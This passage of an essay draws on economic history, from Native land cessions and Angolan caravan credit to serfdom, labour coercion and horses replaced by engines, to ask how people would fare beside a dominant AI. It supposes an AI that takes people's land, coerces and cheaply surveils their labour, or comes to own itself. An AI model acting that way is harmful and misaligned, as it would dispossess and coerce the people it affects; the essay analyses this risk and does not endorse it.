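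However, the land's greater value to settlers doesn't explain why they didn't pay full price for it. They could have done so or rented it, and Carlos and colleagues ask whether secure Native rights would have led to white tenants farming Native land. A high R explains why settlers wanted the land, but they paid so little because C was low. The same would be true of an AI that wanted people's land.

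The California treaties also show that Americans disagreed among themselves, as a single AI would not. In 1807 Congress allowed the army to evict squatters from Native land, but the army rarely did so. As squatters gained political influence, Congress began letting them buy the land they occupied at the minimum price. The Supreme Court held in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the United States still expelled the Cherokee. An agreement with a single AI might last longer because there would be no squatters to break the AI's promises, but the weaker side would also have no Supreme Court or sympathetic officials to argue for it.

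Native nations eventually won some money over those divisions. The Choctaw went to court in 1881 over a debt from an 1830 land cession, and hundreds of other claims followed. A special commission heard many of them from 1946 to 1978 and made awards in 58 per cent of the 550 cases it completed. But the awards rarely included interest. A dollar earning 4 per cent a year from 1850 would have grown to about $50 by 1950, so a tribe that received only the original dollar lost nearly everything it was owed. Courts also subtracted what the government said it had spent on the claimants. Lee reports that the Choctaw won more than $8 million and lost more than $5 million of it to such deductions, including the cost of removing them from their homes.

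These payments are evidence that a stronger side can regret what it took, or at least obey a court that awards compensation. They depended on Americans sharing a legal system and some moral beliefs with the claimants, and an indifferent AI might share neither.

### Villages that kept little to steal

Native nations could negotiate partly because they could fight, but the African villages in Leeson's study usually could not. In the nineteenth century, caravans of traders, typically with 70 or 80 members, travelled inland from the coast of what is now Angola to buy goods for export. Most villages had no defences, and villagers could get guns only from the caravans, which sold them few. A caravan that robbed a village could escape to the coast, and the villagers had little hope of catching it.

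Thompson's model of an AI that pays in advance draws on the villagers' defence against theft, which was to keep little worth stealing and sell on credit. This worked because villagers took their payment mostly in cloth, alcohol and tobacco and soon used it up, so a caravan couldn't return and seize it. They also spread delivery over months or years, so there was never much ivory or rubber in the village at one time. And a caravan that had already paid wanted the villagers alive and well enough to deliver.

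Leeson suggests that creditors also protected indebted villages from other caravans. His main example is traders who arranged for three caravans to be plundered because they thought they had been cheated in a business deal. This is good evidence that traders took revenge for losses, but it doesn't show that they guarded villages.

Some villages held their wealth in cattle or enslaved people, which credit did little to protect. They charged each caravan a tribute before letting it trade. Leeson interprets the tribute as insurance that honest traders paid against the damage robbers did. If three in four caravans are patient enough to trade and the fourth robs the village of goods worth 6, a tribute of 2 from each patient caravan covers the loss. A patient caravan will pay as long as trading is worth at least 2 more to it than robbery.

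The system sometimes gave the weaker side bargaining power. One British traveller complained that villagers who already had plenty of cloth from the coast either refused to sell to him or asked more than he could pay. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior supplied exports worth nearly $4 million a year through Angola alone.

Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, who saw only some of the trade. But the timing supports his argument. Travellers rarely mentioned villagers selling on credit before 1850, when slaves were still an important export. They mentioned it often once the slave trade had declined and caravans wanted ivory, wax and rubber, which villagers could withhold.

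Hunters on Hudson Bay handed over their furs first and received a claim that only the company could honour, whereas in Africa the stronger side paid first and had to wait. In both places the side that had to wait depended on the other, so the order of payment mattered as much as the price.

### Workers who could not leave

If people's work is valuable, a stronger side has a reason to pay for it, but also a reason to force them to do it. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that any two of the following can exist together, but not all three: land that is free for anyone to farm, workers who are free to leave, and landowners who live off other people's work.

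Suppose a family can grow ten sacks of grain a year on land that nobody has claimed. A landowner who wants to hire them must offer at least ten. If his fields are no better, an extra family adds about ten sacks to his harvest, so he has nothing left. If the law stops the family from leaving, he can give them six sacks and keep four. When the population grows and all the land is occupied, he no longer needs that law. Families with nowhere else to go will compete to work for him, and he can live on rent while they remain legally free.

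Domar's main case was Russia. As the state conquered new territory in the sixteenth century, peasants left the crowded centre for the frontier. The government depended on landowners for its army, and the landowners needed peasants to support them, so it restricted the peasants' right to move and then abolished it in 1649. Land was also plentiful in the American South, where an enslaved young man fit for field work could be sold for more than $1,000 in the 1850s. The seller received the whole price, which reflected how much more the man's work was worth than his keep.

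Domar recognised a major exception. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in much of western Europe from 1347 onwards, making workers scarce and land plentiful. His reasoning implies that serfdom should have returned. English landowners did get a law limiting wages, but over the following century wages rose and serfdom faded. Domar concluded that politics mattered as well as the supply of land and labour.

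In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model an employer who can use force as well as wages to get work out of someone. When workers are scarce, what they make sells for more, so the employer gains more by forcing them to work harder. But scarcity also improves workers' outside options, because other employers want them and they can find work in towns. The better a worker's alternative, the more an employer has to give up to use force on them. Scarcity therefore increases coercion if the first effect is stronger and reduces it if the second is. On this view, a growing town that accepted runaways could protect a peasant from coercion better than a rise in the price of grain.

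In the same model, employers use more force on workers with worse alternatives, and those workers work harder because of it. If people could deal with only one dominant AI and their work were very valuable to it, it would have a strong incentive to coerce them, and they would have no alternatives to reduce that coercion. The argument that people's labour will keep its value is therefore better support for the claim that people will survive than for the claim that they will gain.

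Forced labour also had limits that might not apply to an AI. Owners had to pay for guards and overseers, catch runaways and live in fear of revolts, which made hired workers a better choice for some employers. An AI might watch people for almost nothing. Slave-owners also needed people's labour, because they had no machine that could pick cotton. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* observes that a conqueror may take both land and labour, but that if he can't command the labour, the conquered people may die. They might also die if he could command their labour but no longer wanted it.

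### Horses and engines

An owner feeds a working animal as long as its work is worth more than its feed. Steam power at first increased the demand for horses, because railways carried far more goods than wagons had and horses hauled those goods to and from the stations. The number of horses in the United States grew throughout the age of steam, and there were about 25 million horses and mules around 1920. Then farmers bought tractors and lorries, and by 1960 about 3 million were left.

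Feed was a large part of what a horse cost. Around 1915, American farmers used roughly 90 million acres, about a quarter of their cropland, to feed horses and mules, or about three and a half acres per animal. A farmer who replaced six horses with a tractor could free 21 acres. If each acre could bring in $10 a year from wheat or beef, the tractor would earn him $210 a year even if it ploughed no faster than the horses. This is the opportunity cost from the earlier rule. Although the horses could still pull, the land that fed them had become worth more in other uses.

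Forty years is longer than most horses live, so owners could have caused most of the decline by breeding fewer, although they also sent many to slaughter. Horse numbers have since recovered to several million because people enjoy riding them, but remain far below the peak. These horses survive because their owners value them for their own sake, which is W in the rule.

Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that people won't share the horses' fate, because people and AIs differ more than horses and engines did. He treats an engine as roughly 100 times better than a horse at all of a horse's work, so the two are close to perfect substitutes, meaning that one replaces a fixed number of the other in every task. An AI, however, might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. People would then specialise in economics, and more AI would make their work more productive. He adds that people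 can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor, and that people own the AIs and will spend some of the income on things other people make.

Several readers rejected his account of horses because engines were not better by the same margin at everything. A horse can find its own food, heal from injuries, produce more horses and walk home while the driver sleeps. These advantages did not save most horses, so the readers saw no reason to expect that people's special strengths would save them.

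Suppose an engine can do the ploughing of ten horses or the hauling of 100, and that a horse costs $200 a year to keep. If the engine costs $3,000 a year, it costs $300 for each horse it replaces at ploughing and $30 for each horse it replaces at hauling, so horses keep the ploughing and lose the hauling. If the engine's yearly cost falls to $1,500, ploughing costs $150 per horse replaced and horses lose that too, even though the engine is still ten times better at hauling than at ploughing. So Tabarrok is right that unequal abilities create work for the weaker side, but only while the stronger side's time is expensive.

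The readers' strongest reply was therefore about supply. One reader estimated that raising a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. When engines had even a small advantage over horses, manufacturers could build more of them, which lowered their price until horses had few tasks left. How cheap copies of an AI become, however, depends on the same limits that the models of wages disagree about.

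Tabarrok's point about ownership is more convincing, at least for people who own something. Horses had no land, savings or votes, and, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes, they couldn't opt out of working for their owners, so Ricardo's law never applied to them. A horse that owned the three and a half acres that fed it could have stayed there after the tractor arrived, as long as the farmer respected its claim. One reader doubted that people's claims would last, since some AIs may eventually own themselves and perhaps one another. The Cherokee had farms, a government and a favourable Supreme Court ruling, but still lost their land in Georgia.
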